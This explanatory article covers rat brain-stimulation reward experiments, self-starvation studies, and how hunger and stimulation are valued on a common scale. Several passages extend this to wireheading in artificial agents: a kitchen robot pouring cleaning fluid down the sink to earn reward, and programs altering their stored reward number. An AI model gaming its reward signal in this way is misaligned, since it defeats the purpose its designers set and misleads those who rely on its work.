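# When reward is separated from the activity it normally tracks: why animals and artificial agents may neglect what keeps them going

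## What does it mean for a reward to come apart from the activity it tracks?

Animals eat partly because eating is rewarding, and the reward normally comes with nourishment. But a weak electric current through a fine wire in the right part of a rat's brain also acts as a reward, much as food does, without giving the rat any nourishment. James Olds and Peter Milner (1954) first reported this effect, which psychologists call brain stimulation reward, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. It raised the question of whether an animal that can get a reward without the activity that normally produces it will neglect that activity, even when its survival depends on it. Researchers have since asked the same question about drug users and about computer programs that learn from reward.

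### How Olds and Milner found the effect

Olds found it because he missed his target. In 1953 he came from Harvard to Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal, where he planned to stimulate the reticular formation, a part of the midbrain involved in sleep and arousal. Milner, still a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. In Olds's first rat, the tip landed well forward of the midbrain, according to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015), by his former student Norgren. The rat died before the tests were over and nobody could examine its brain, so the exact spot remains uncertain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) places it in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, based on an X-ray.

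Olds had put this rat in a large open box and given its brain a brief shock whenever it walked into one particular corner. The rat kept coming back to the corner. He then found he could steer it almost anywhere by giving a small shock for each step in the right direction. In a further test, Olds kept the rat without food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms. It received the shock halfway along the right arm. Olds wrote that the rat learned to go to that point, always stopped there and never reached the food (quoted in Thompson, 1999, *James Olds*).

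Olds and Milner measured the effect by letting the rats deliver the current themselves. Milner built a Skinner box, a small enclosure with a lever, and wired it so that each press sent current to the electrode. The first rat in the box took a few minutes to learn and then pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

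In the 1954 paper's experiment, each rat spent three hours with the lever's current on and half an hour with it off, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Olds and Milner recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. They classed a brain site as rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on than with it off, punishing if it pressed less, and neutral if there was no difference. The historian Thomas Moynihan and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), quote a rate from the paper of 1,920 presses an hour, about one every two seconds.

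Later work produced much higher rates. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that without current, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the box's only opening, and five or fewer times in each hour after that. With current, the rate depended on where the electrode sat. It was about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain, often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and as high as 7,000 in one part of the midbrain. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, after which the rat had to let go and press again. Of 76 electrodes that Olds placed in an early survey, 36 produced repeated self-stimulation and only 11 produced avoidance.

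Fast pressing alone does not prove that the current is a reward. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (1970), Olds recounts two other explanations that colleagues suggested. The shock might agitate the animal so that it kept hitting the lever by accident, since the animal and the lever were large and the box was small. Or each shock might leave something like an itch, which the next shock relieved. To test both explanations, Olds had hungry rats run a maze for current alone. He timed their first run of each day, when they had received no shock since the day before. These runs took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds over the next three days. An itch or agitation would have had to last overnight to explain this, and agitation would not teach a rat the way through a maze.

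### Reward, drive and the sum of future reward

Reward here means the signal that makes an animal or a learning program more likely to repeat whatever produced it. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether the animal feels pleasure. Olds and others soon spoke of "pleasure centers", but neuroscientists have since suggested that the current may produce wanting without liking, so that the animal craves the next press but does not enjoy it. The argument about neglect does not depend on which view is right, because a rat may pass by its food whether it enjoys the current or only craves it.

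A drive is an internal state, such as hunger or thirst, that grows with a bodily need and pushes behaviour towards relieving it. In the early 1950s many psychologists thought that reward was simply the reduction of a drive. On this theory a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food because food relieves its hunger, and an animal without needs has no reward to learn from. Self-stimulation experiments badly damaged the theory, because rats with full stomachs worked hard for an electric current to the brain that relieved no need anyone could identify. If reward and relief are separate events in the brain, reward can lead an animal away from what it needs, which could hardly happen if reward were always the relief of a need.

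Computer scientists use the word reward in nearly the same way. In reinforcement learning, a method by which a program learns through trial and error, the program (the "agent") takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and takes another action. Over many trials it comes to favour the actions that lead to high numbers. What it tries to make large is usually the sum of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on how organisms and machines might fake their own reward, writes out this sum, which in the usual symbols is

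r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step of delay.

The discount factor can reverse a decision. Suppose an animal has to go out into the cold to find food, and the cold gives it a reward of −1 now while the food gives it a reward of 10 five steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the food is currently worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, so the trip is worth making. With a factor of 0.6, the food is worth only about 0.8, which doesn't make up for the cold, so the animal stays where it is. Going into the cold has only instrumental value here, meaning that it is valuable because it leads to something else the animal values. For some agents, food itself might have only instrumental value, as fuel for getting a different reward.

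### Why evolution and programmers both rely on a stand-in

A rat that starves to death has no chance to learn to eat more, and a rat that breeds successfully does so too long after any particular meal to connect the two. Animals therefore need to learn from a signal that arrives within moments of the act and usually goes with later survival. Sweetness is such a signal because it comes with the first bite and, for most of evolutionary history, what tasted sweet contained usable energy.

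Natural selection matched rewards to survival. Animals differed in what they found rewarding, and those whose rewards agreed best with fitness, meaning success in passing on genes, left more descendants. Tomasik points out that once a general learning mechanism exists, selection needs to adjust only the basic rewards, because learning spreads their value to the places and actions that lead to them. Animals pursue sweetness, warmth or sex rather than fitness itself, and artificial sweetener works on them because the reward depends only on the taste.

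In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal and Conover (1996) express the same idea in economic terms. They treat a thing's utility, meaning its worth to the animal at the moment of choice, as a subjective estimate of how much it could contribute to fitness. To choose between food and salt, an animal must also put the two estimates on a single scale, or common currency, so that it can rank them.

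Their account also explains why a crude electrode works, even though we wouldn't expect to give a computer meaningful data by sending pulses through a wire pushed into its processor. Shizgal and Conover propose that the current acts at a late stage of the brain's evaluation, where the qualities of a thing (sweet, salty, wet) have dropped out and only an amount remains. A burst of activity at that stage would need no fine pattern, because more activity means more value. The rat's brain would register a high value without the rat perceiving an object such as a piece of cheese. This is a hypothesis about where the current acts, but it fits their finding that rats trade current against sugar solution in an orderly way. Rats give up moderately strong stimulation when sugar is on offer, but work for the same stimulation when it is not.

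Some substances reliably make reward a wrong estimate of benefit. In *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*, Nesse and Berridge (1997) argue that drugs which induce positive emotions give "a false signal of a fitness benefit". Pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection, are evolutionarily new. They bypass the systems that normally assess what an animal has found and act on the older mechanisms that control emotion and behaviour. Reward can also mislead animals without drugs. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that birds preferred fake eggs that were bigger and spottier than real ones, and neglected their own offspring for them.

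Programmers, by contrast, use stand-ins because they often cannot write down what they want in a form that a machine can measure. Moynihan and Sandberg imagine someone who wants a robot to keep the kitchen clean. Cleanliness is hard to measure, so the owner rewards the robot for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, and comes home to find it pouring fluid down the sink. Unlike the owner, evolution had no purpose in mind for the rat, but in both cases a measurable signal replaces the thing that matters, and the learner responds only to the signal.

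Decoupling here means the separation of reward from the activity or condition it normally tracks, and it comes in degrees. Part of the activity may remain, as when a bird sits on a fake egg or the kitchen robot handles cleaning fluid. Direct reward leaves out the activity altogether, as when an electric current reaches the brain or a program changes the stored number that records its reward.

The popular word for this is wireheading. Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in his 1969 story *Death by Ecstasy*, in which an investigator finds a friend starved to death with a current still running into the pleasure centre of his brain. In writing on artificial intelligence, wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal or its inputs instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Writers disagree about borderline cases. Moynihan and Sandberg count the kitchen robot as wireheading,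 while Tomasik uses the word only for faking the signal.

### The argument in five premises

Moynihan and Sandberg worry that an agent that can collect reward without doing the work has no obvious reason ever to stop. Such a compulsion could be deadly for an animal that must meet several needs to survive. Food is pleasing, but an animal that can get the pleasure without eating may pursue it instead of searching for food.

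This is persuasive at first reading, and it runs several assumptions together. Separated, they are:

1. The agent chooses what it expects to bring the most reward.
2. It feeds for the sake of the reward that feeding brings.
3. The direct route brings more reward per unit of time than feeding does.
4. Time spent on one is lost to the other.
5. No separate signal of need outweighs the direct reward.

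The conclusion is that the agent stops feeding. For a machine, "feeding" stands for whatever keeps it running, such as recharging a battery.

Some invented numbers show how the premises work together. Suppose that a press takes one second and brings 1 unit of reward, while a meal takes 100 seconds to find and eat and brings 40. The agent cannot press during those 100 seconds, so it gives up 100 units to gain 40. An agent that goes by reward alone will skip the meal. Now suppose that hunger makes the meal more rewarding. The agent will still press if the meal is worth 80 units, but it will eat if the meal is worth 120. In this example, premise 5 means that hunger never raises the meal's value above 100 units and that no other alarm interrupts the pressing.

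Premise 2 is that the agent eats for the reward in eating, which excludes an agent that eats to stay alive and keep pressing. For such an agent, food would keep its instrumental value however little reward eating gave. Whether an agent can reason this way depends on how well it predicts the effects of starving and how heavily it discounts the future. The argument therefore applies most strongly to short-sighted learners.

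Premise 3 looks safer, at least for the best electrode sites. Shizgal and Conover note that a single response both obtains the current and "consumes" it, whereas food takes time to find and chew, and that the current does not satiate, while each mouthful of food makes the next less attractive. Olds recorded a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. He also found that well-fed rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the current, enduring far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to reach food. But rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down markedly when they had the lever all day. One that pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for an hour a day pressed only 1,000 times when it had it for 24 hours, so premise 3 may stop holding for such an animal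 after the first hour or so.

Premises 3 and 4 are about the situation. They depend on the strength of the current, the effort that food requires, and whether the lever and the food are within reach at the same time, all of which an experimenter can change without changing the animal's nature. Premises 1, 2 and 5 are about the agent's design, meaning how it makes choices and what signals it has. Evolution has already settled a rat's design, so researchers can only find out what it is, but a programmer can make premise 5 false by building in a low-battery signal that overrides everything else. Even a perfect demonstration in rats would therefore show what happens to an agent with a rat's design, not how every artificial agent must behave.

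The evidence that rats will give up food for brain stimulation to the point of danger comes from experiments done after Olds and Milner's work of 1954. These later experiments offered hungry rats both at once during a single short meal each day. Moynihan and Sandberg state that no rats died in the original experiments, although retellings often have them pressing the lever until they starved. According to Norgren, the first rat did die before Olds had finished with it, but Norgren gives no cause and does not mention starvation. In any case, three hours at a lever is too short a time for a healthy rat to starve.

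## Do animals give up food and water for direct brain stimulation?

Some animals give up food or water for direct brain stimulation if the current is strong enough and they have only a short time each day to eat or drink. To test this, experimenters have to track a hungry or thirsty animal's intake or weight over several days while the stimulation is available. Psychologists began doing this in the early 1960s and called the neglect self-deprivation, or self-starvation when the animal neglected food.

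### One hour a day to eat

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave rats one hour a day to press a bar for food. They then let the rats press for electrical stimulation of the brain during the same hour. Ten of the rats had electrodes aimed at the back of the hypothalamus, where the medial forebrain bundle passes through. This thick tract of nerve fibres links the midbrain with the front of the brain. Four others had electrodes in the septal area, further forward.

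Six of the ten hypothalamic rats spent most of the hour pressing for current, all but ignored the food, and starved themselves. The other four kept their weight, as did all four septal rats. Since eight of the fourteen rats ate enough within the hour, neither the surgery nor the timetable can explain why the other six starved. The difference was the position of the electrode, which lay well inside the bundle in the six rats that starved themselves and further to the side in the four hypothalamic rats that kept eating.

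G. Spies reported a similar result in the same journal that year, in *Food versus intracranial self-stimulation reinforcement in food-deprived rats*. Spies kept rats on 5 grams of food a day and tested them for up to ten days in a T-shaped maze, with food in one arm and brain stimulation in the other. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus kept choosing the stimulation, while rats with electrodes elsewhere switched to food within two days.

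The rats had to travel to get the current, as in Olds's maze test, so agitation at a lever alone does not explain their choice. In Spies's comparison rats, the need for food outweighed the direct reward within two days, an outcome that the argument for neglect has to rule out. Whether hunger can outweigh the stimulation therefore depends on the electrode, even among rats on the same diet.

Thirsty rats can also neglect water for brain stimulation. Morgan and Mogenson (1966), in *Preference of water-deprived rats for stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus*, let rats choose between a lever for water and a lever for current, and varied both the strength of the current and the time without water. The rats chose water at low currents but stimulation at higher ones, where they did not drink as much as they needed even after 71 hours without water.

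A third case involves salt, which rats without adrenal glands cannot retain and normally seek out. Eckert and Lewis (1967) offered salt-deprived rats without adrenal glands a choice between salt and brain stimulation. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, count the result as another instance of animals neglecting a bodily need in favor of stimulation.

### Does the current take away the appetite?

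Another possible explanation for these results is that the current makes the rat feel full, or upsets it so that it cannot eat. In either case, the rat would not be giving up food for the sake of a reward. A rat that felt full would be acting on false information about its needs, like a driver who runs out of petrol because the fuel gauge is stuck. The argument for neglect therefore depends on showing that the rat is hungry and still presses for stimulation.

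Researchers have suggested two ways the current itself could make rats eat less. Spies suggested that in the self-starving rats it activated the brain mechanisms that normally signal food intake, and so reduced hunger without food. Routtenberg and Lindy instead suggested side effects, since current in the lateral and posterior hypothalamus can change body temperature and blood glucose and make the animal more restless, and any of these can reduce eating.

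Some earlier findings already counted against the idea that the current acts like a meal. Olds had delivered current to freely fed rats for an hour a day, in half-second bursts that the rats did not control, and measured how much they ate. Current at sites towards the side of the posterior hypothalamus made them eat more, while current nearer the midline sometimes made them eat less. He then let the same rats press for the current themselves. They usually pressed at extremely high rates at the sites where current increased eating, and much more slowly at the sites where it reduced eating. If rats pressed because the current relieved their hunger, we would expect them to press faster at the sites where it reduced eating.

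*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), a short report in *Science*, found the same overlap between feeding and reward. Every rat whose electrode made it eat also pressed for the current at a high rate. Depriving the rats of food often made them press much more, a result Spies could have used, since a hungry animal might well work harder for something that felt like a meal. The overlap therefore could not settle whether the current reduced the appetite of self-starving rats, which had to be tested directly.

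### Playing the current back

In *Competition between food and rewarding brain shock* (1971), Stutz, Rossi and Bowring gave brain stimulation without any pressing to rats that had starved themselves when they had to press for it. The rats' responding for food did not fall as it had when the two rewards competed. The researchers concluded that the stimulation had not interfered with the regulation of hunger, and that the rats had preferred a very potent, immediate reward.

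Rossi and Stutz repeated the test in 1978 with both food and water, starting with water. Each rat went without water for 23½ hours, then spent half an hour in a small box where each press of a lever delivered a tenth of a millilitre. These daily sessions continued until the rat's rate of pressing had been steady for at least three days. For the next four days, a second lever on the opposite wall also worked, and each press on it sent 0.3 seconds of current to the electrode. The box measured 30 by 20 centimetres, so the two levers were only a few steps apart for a rat.

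During those four days the experimenters recorded on magnetic tape when each rat pressed for current. They then disconnected the current and waited until the rat was again pressing steadily for water. In the last four days only the water lever worked, but the tape controlled the stimulator, so the rat received the bursts it had earlier given itself, in the same pattern over the half-hour, without having to do anything.

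Pressing for water did not drop significantly in any group when a tape recorder switched on the current. If the current had reduced pressing during the competition by quenching thirst, making the rats feel ill or leaving them too agitated to drink, it should have done so just as well when played back. After two weeks with free food and water, the same rats repeated the whole procedure with 45-milligram food pellets in place of water, and the played-back current again produced no significant drop in pressing.

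Only one of the four comparisons showed a significant change, and it was in the opposite direction. The rats that had starved themselves pressed more for food during the playback than in the recovery period before it, but no more than they had before the competition began. Rossi and Stutz guess that these rats had lost more weight than the others and needed longer to recover, so they were still pressing below their normal rate during the recovery period.

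In the competition, a rat had to leave the food lever to get current, so time spent on one was lost to the other. During the playback, the rat received current without giving up feeding time, and it ate and drank as usual. This suggests that receiving reward from another source does not by itself make a rat stop feeding, and that neglect begins when the rat has to give up feeding to get the reward. This interpretation assumes that the current was still rewarding when the rat did nothing to get it, which the experiment did not check.

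A much longer experiment had a similar result, with one qualification. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015) tested whether stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, which doctors were trying as a treatment for severe depression, would harm an animal's health. They stimulated the bundle continuously for three to six weeks on both sides of the brain in twelve rats, with food and water always in the cage. Four more rats had electrodes but received no current.

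At first the stimulated rats ate about a quarter less than the others and lost 4 to 6 percent of their weight. All three stimulated groups returned to their starting weight 16 to 25 days after stimulation began, while it was still on. Their intake of water and sugar solution never changed. Furlanetti and colleagues attribute the early weight loss to increased exploration, since the rats moved about far more than usual in the first days.

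So current in the bundle can reduce eating somewhat, which the half-hour playback sessions may have been too short to reveal. But a temporary drop of a quarter is far smaller than the near-total neglect in the choice experiments. Furlanetti and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these "unambiguously refute" the old idea that the reward of stimulation outweighs the need to eat. Their rats never had to choose between current and food, and could not connect the current with anything they did, as the researchers note when explaining why their findings differ from Routtenberg's. They also set the current just below the level that made a rat circle or become hyperactive, and did not test whether the rats would work for it. Their results refute only the belief that such stimulation is in itself incompatible with an animal's health.

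### The same eight rats

Rossi and Stutz had a second reason for testing food and water in the same animals. If stimulating a certain spot in the brain imitates a meal, a rat should give up food for it but not water. If the rat merely prefers the stronger of two rewards, a rat that gives up food should give up water too.

The experimenters started with 22 rats and kept the 16 that pressed for current at least 50 times in ten minutes. They set each rat's current at the level that produced the fastest pressing without convulsions or disturbed movement. They counted a rat as a self-depriver if it pressed for food or water at less than half its earlier rate on each of the four days of competition and showed no sign of recovering over that period.

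Eight of the sixteen rats met this standard with water, and the same eight met it with food. If the two results had been unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would have been 1 in 12,870. On average, the self-deprivers went well beyond the standard, almost completely neglecting both food and water while the current was available.

Rossi and Stutz also tested whether a single electrode might reach the mechanisms for hunger and thirst at once, because the theory that stimulation mimics a meal could still hold if it did. Other researchers had shown that current through one electrode can set off several kinds of behaviour. Rossi and Stutz put each rat in a chamber with food pellets, a water bottle and small blocks of wood, and turned on the current ten times for 30 seconds each, at the strength used in the earlier tests. No rat ate, drank or gnawed in response.

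On its own this is modest evidence. Rossi and Stutz say that experimenters usually need different settings to trigger eating than to obtain self-stimulation, and a current that suppressed appetite would not be expected to trigger eating. The playback is stronger evidence because it measured eating and drinking directly and would have detected an effect on hunger and thirst together as easily as an effect on one of them. Together with the matching groups of eight, it makes preference the better explanation. A common currency in the brain is one possible explanation for why animals would prefer current to goods as different as food, water and salt.

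### Where the electrode sits and how strong the reward is

Rossi and Stutz examined the brains and found that seven of the eight self-deprivers had electrodes directly in the medial forebrain bundle. The eighth had its electrode in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain area where the bundle's fibres come together. None of the rats that kept eating and drinking had an electrode in the bundle. Three of these rats had electrodes in the diagonal band, which belongs to the septal region, two in the preoptic area in front of the hypothalamus, and three around the lateral hypothalamic area.

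Rossi and Stutz had aimed 11 of the 16 electrodes at the bundle where it crosses the lateral hypothalamus, and the three that ended up beside it were in rats that kept eating. Routtenberg and Lindy had seen the same thing in their four rats with hypothalamic electrodes. A rat brain is small, so a slight difference in electrode placement seems to determine whether the animal neglects its food.

Rossi and Stutz explain this by the number of fibres the current reaches. In the lateral hypothalamus the fibres are tightly bundled, so one electrode excites many of them. Further forward the bundle splits into smaller strands, so an electrode there excites fewer fibres and produces a weaker reward. Consistent with this, the rats that later deprived themselves were already pressing for current at a significantly higher rate than the others before the competition.

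The main weakness of the experiment is that the rats with electrodes in the bundle also had the strongest reward, so the results cannot show whether the location or the strength of the reward mattered. Any sufficiently strong reward might have the same effect, or there might be something special about these fibres. Rossi and Stutz acknowledge this. They write that separating the two explanations would require finding a site outside the bundle and the ventral tegmental area that rats work just as hard to stimulate, and that nobody had reported one.

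Another way to study the problem is to leave the electrode in place and change the strength of the stimulation. In Morgan and Mogenson's experiment, rats chose water at low currents and stimulation at high ones. But a stronger current also spreads further from the tip and excites additional cells, so it changes the effective site a little.

A cleaner test changes the number of electrical pulses without changing the current, so that each added pulse makes roughly the same nerve cells fire once more. Shizgal and Conover used this method when they gave a rat a choice between stimulation and sugar solution. When each burst contained few pulses, the rat took the sugar almost every time. When they added pulses, it preferred the stimulation. The strength of the reward therefore matters even when the site stays fixed. The rat was giving up a sweet drink, not risking its life, but the result makes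 Rossi and Stutz's reading more plausible.

It is still unclear whether the site of stimulation matters independently of its strength. The bundle is also an imprecise location, since Furlanetti and colleagues cite studies that distinguish up to 50 groups of fibres within it. The association with the bundle may also have exceptions. Rossi and Stutz list a 1961 experiment by Falk among the earlier ones in which thirsty rats gave up water for electrical stimulation. Falk stimulated the septal area, but the rats that Rossi and Stutz stimulated there all kept feeding, as did Routtenberg and Lindy's.

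### How far did the neglect go?

The self-starvation experiments gave rats only a short time each day to get food or water. This is less dramatic than the name, which suggests a rat dying beside a full food tray. Rossi and Stutz counted presses for food or water during half an hour a day over four days, so each rat had two hours of choosing in total for each kind of reward. For the other 23½ hours of the day, it could not get the withheld food or water, whatever it preferred. Routtenberg and Lindy gave their rats one hour of access a day and judged them mainly by weight. In both experiments, the schedule kept the rat from food or water for most of the day, and brain stimulation took up the short period in which it could have made up for this.

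It is harder to say whether any rat was allowed to die. All sixteen of Rossi and Stutz's rats survived the tests, and the experimenters then killed them with an overdose of anaesthetic to locate the electrodes. In their summary, Routtenberg and Lindy describe the four hypothalamic rats that kept their weight as "surviving", which may mean that some of the other six died, but neither they nor Morgan and Mogenson mention any deaths in their summaries. It seems that the self-depriving rats would have died had they continued. None of these results shows how many would have resumed eating or drinking at the last moment, although Spies's lateral hypothalamic rats showed no sign of doing so during the tests.

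Citing Routtenberg and Lindy and a 1984 review by Frank and Stutz, Shizgal writes in a later book chapter that when brief, intense bursts of current to the lateral hypothalamus are continuously available, rats will work for them at the cost of their only chance to eat that day. Popular versions of the story usually drop these conditions, leaving the claim that a rat will always press a lever for pleasure until it starves.

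Most of the rats described here did not give up food for brain stimulation. Of the thirty in Routtenberg and Lindy's and Rossi and Stutz's experiments, sixteen fed themselves while the current was available and fourteen neglected their food. The sixteen included eight that Rossi and Stutz had selected because they pressed for current readily, so even a rat that presses readily may still stop to eat. The rats that did neglect food or water did not always do so. Morgan and Mogenson's rats went back to water when the current was weak, and Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats ate normally once they no longer had to press for stimulation.

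Retellings also leave out the feeding schedule, which can be dangerous even without brain stimulation. In 1967, Routtenberg and Kuznesof reported that rats starved themselves when they lived in running wheels and could eat only at restricted times.

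## Why does hunger fail to pull the animal back?

Hunger makes food more valuable to a rat, but it does not make the current less valuable. If the current is strong enough, food may never become as valuable, however long the rat has gone without eating. This explanation of self-starvation follows from Shizgal and Conover's account of how the brain works out what things are worth. It bears on premise 5 of the argument for neglect, that no separate signal of need outweighs the direct reward. A rat has signals of need, but on this account hunger only raises the value of food when the rat compares it with the current, and does not override the comparison.

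### Where hunger enters the calculation

Even with a common currency, an animal must still work out what each good is worth. Shizgal and Conover imagine a shopper choosing between cheese and ham at the same price. The shopper must judge what each is worth at that moment, which may depend on whether ham has recently made them ill. Comparing a cheese sandwich with a more expensive one containing cheese and ham is harder, because the shopper must also add two values together. An animal looking for food constantly faces this last problem, because each food is a mixture of energy, minerals and water, and the animal needs more of some than of others.

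The body's needs have to enter this calculation before the brain reduces each option to a single number. Suppose a rat short of salt had already assigned a sip of salt water the value 4 and a sip of sugar water the value 5. A signal of salt shortage that acted on those numbers would raise both, since neither number indicates which drink is salty, and the rat would be no more likely to choose the salt. Shizgal and Conover therefore propose that bodily state adjusts the value of each food while the brain still registers what kind of food it is. Only then does the brain put the values on a common scale, and the rat takes the option with the larger value.

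A need seems to make an animal seek the particular thing it lacks. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* describes experiments by Wolf in which sodium-depleted rats licked sodium chloride vigorously within seconds of tasting it, even at a concentration that rats normally avoid. They also licked sodium bicarbonate, but hardly touched potassium chloride or calcium chloride. A need can also lead an animal to prefer a place where it remembers finding what it lacks. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When the experimenters later removed both drinks, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. These preferences reversed when the experimenters swapped which rats were deprived.

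On this account, the current acts after the brain has adjusted a reward's value for need. Shizgal develops the idea in his later book chapter, where he divides the brain's processing of a reward into three channels. One identifies the reward and its location, another tracks when it arrives, and a third evaluates it. Stimulation gives the timing and evaluating channels a usable signal but gives the identifying channel only noise. The rat can therefore learn that the lever delivers something valuable, and how soon, but not whether it is food, water or something else. Hunger cannot lead the rat to dismiss the current as useless, because nothing in the signal shows that it isn't food.

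### Four experiments with sugar, salt and current

Conover and Shizgal tested this account with a food reward designed to resemble the current as closely as possible. They gave each rat an electrode aimed at the lateral hypothalamus, a tube into the mouth and another into the stomach. Touching one empty drinking spout pumped less than a tenth of a millilitre of strong sugar solution into the rat's mouth, and touching a second spout delivered a burst of current. The rat did not have to find or chew anything. What it swallowed drained out through the stomach tube, so it could keep tasting sugar without filling up.

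The experiments began with a choice between sugar and electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which Conover and Shizgal (1994) used in *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation* to test whether rats value the two rewards on a common scale. One rat chose sugar over bursts of 34 and 38 pulses, although it worked for those bursts when no sugar was available. This rules out a simple rule such as taking the stimulation whenever it exceeds some minimum. The rat seems to have compared the two rewards and taken the larger.

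The same researchers then tested whether the two rewards add up. They paired the sugar with a burst of current that the rat liked about as much, and let the rat choose between the pair and a second burst alone. The second burst had to grow from 48 pulses to 68 before the rat gave up the pair, so current and sugar together were worth more than sugar alone. Five of the six rats preferred the pair to its electrical part alone. Two rewards can add up only if they share the property being measured, which here is their worth to the rat.

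To find out how hunger affects values on this common scale, the researchers had to change the rat's bodily state and see which values changed. In *Effects of sodium depletion on competition and summation between rewarding effects*, Conover, Woodside and Shizgal (1994) gave rats a drug that made them lose sodium, and replaced the sugar with a mild salt solution. The depleted rats gave up bursts of current for salt water, which they had not done when they had enough sodium. But when only the current was on offer, they took as many bursts at each strength as before. The shortage had raised the value of salt without changing the value of the current.

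The fourth experiment tested the effect of fullness instead of need. In *Differential-effects of postingestive feedback on the reward value of sucrose* (Conover and Shizgal, 1994), rats chose between a burst of current and the same burst with sugar added. When an open stomach tube let the sugar drain out, they preferred the combination for the whole half-hour. When the tube was closed, the sugar stayed in the stomach, reaching about 30 millilitres by the end, a very large meal for a rat. The preference then faded during the session, and two rats ended up choosing the current without the sugar. A further test showed that the load in the stomach was not itself a punishment.

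Yet rats worked for the current alone about as hard after this meal as before it. In a later summary, however, Shizgal wrote that the current sometimes lost some value, though much less than the sugar did.

The last two experiments are good evidence that bodily state changes the value of food before the effect of the current is added. They also show why it matters that rats do not become satiated on the current. Satiation allows an animal with several needs to meet them all. A rat that is both hungry and thirsty can eat until food is worth less to it than water, and then drink. If food is competing with a current that keeps its value, the rat may never switch to eating.

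### How a crude current can pass for value

An electrode makes the cells near its tip fire in step, which no natural stimulus is likely to do. Whether this matters depends on how the cells carry information. Coarse stimulation of the auditory nerve produces a noisy jumble of tones because it simultaneously activates fibres that normally carry different pitches. But when Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated a small part of a monkey's visual cortex, the monkey's judgements of movement changed systematically, because neighbouring cells there respond to the same direction of movement.

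Shizgal compares this with seeing in dim light. Only one type of light receptor in the eye is then active, so the brain cannot tell a change of colour from a change of brightness, and we see in shades of grey. A one-dimensional signal can convey how much there is of something, but not what it is. Value needs only one dimension, but recognising food takes many, such as taste, smell and texture, and a coarse current is unlikely to imitate all of them at once.

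Direct evidence suggests that the strength of the reward from stimulation depends on the total number of times the relevant cells fire within a short period, whichever cells they are. A hundred cells firing ten times each have the same rewarding effect as twenty cells firing fifty times each, because both make a thousand firings. Experimenters can therefore use a weaker current, which reaches fewer cells, and make up the loss by delivering the pulses faster. If the brain counts the firings that sugar causes in the same way, a burst of current can match the value of sugar without resembling it in any other respect.

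### How much hunger would be enough?

Suppose food is worth 2 to a rat when it is full and 10 when it is starving, rising evenly in between. The value of stimulation depends on the electrode and stays the same however hungry the rat gets.

| Hunger | Value of food | Choice if the current is worth 6 | Choice if the current is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Current | Current |
| One quarter | 4 | Current | Current |
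| Half | 6 | Either | Current |
| Three quarters | 8 | Food | Current |
| Starving | 10 | Food | Current |

The animal chooses the weaker current over food at first and switches to food as it gets hungrier, but it chooses the stronger current at every level of hunger. These results reproduce the two groups in Spies's maze, where some rats switched to food within two days and others kept choosing stimulation. Both kinds of rat get hungrier in the same way and follow the same rule, differing only in how much they value the stimulation.

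In this example, even the rat with the weaker current stays about half hungry for as long as the current is available, though it survives. It eats until food is worth less than 6, returns to the lever, and leaves again when hunger raises the value of food above 6.

Hunger can therefore pull the animal back only if the highest value it can give to food exceeds the highest value that stimulation can have. The value of stimulation has a limit too. In choice experiments by Gallistel's group, which Shizgal describes, it rose steeply as the stimulation got stronger and then levelled off. The theory doesn't determine which limit is higher, but the rats that starved themselves suggest that stimulation has the higher limit at the best electrode sites, at least over the few days the experiments lasted. Wild rats never had to choose between food and electrical brain stimulation, so there was no selection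 against this preference.

The example leaves out that a recent burst of stimulation makes a rat want another. In experiments by Deutsch, Adams and Metzner (1964) and Wasserman, Gomita and Gallistel (1982), thirsty rats chose between water and stimulation. They chose stimulation if they had received some free shortly before, and water otherwise. A rat at a lever has nearly always just had a burst, so it is usually in the condition that led thirsty rats to choose stimulation over water.

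Shizgal thinks that a recent burst of current raises the rat's expectation of more. A rat given a burst at the start of a runway will try to climb over the barrier to reach the lever at the far end. After a few runs in which the lever no longer works, the rat responds to the same burst by lying down and yawning, so the burst does not simply excite the animal. But this aftereffect cannot fully explain self-deprivation, because Rossi and Stutz's rats neglected their food and water on all four days even though they began each session after almost a day without current, when any aftereffect should have worn off.

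### When hunger makes the current stronger

Unlike the need for sodium in the sodium experiment, hunger makes stimulation more rewarding at some sites, which works against the animal leaving it to eat. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* reported an early sign of this, that hungry rats pressed faster for stimulation. The result is hard to interpret, because a hungry rat may just be more active.

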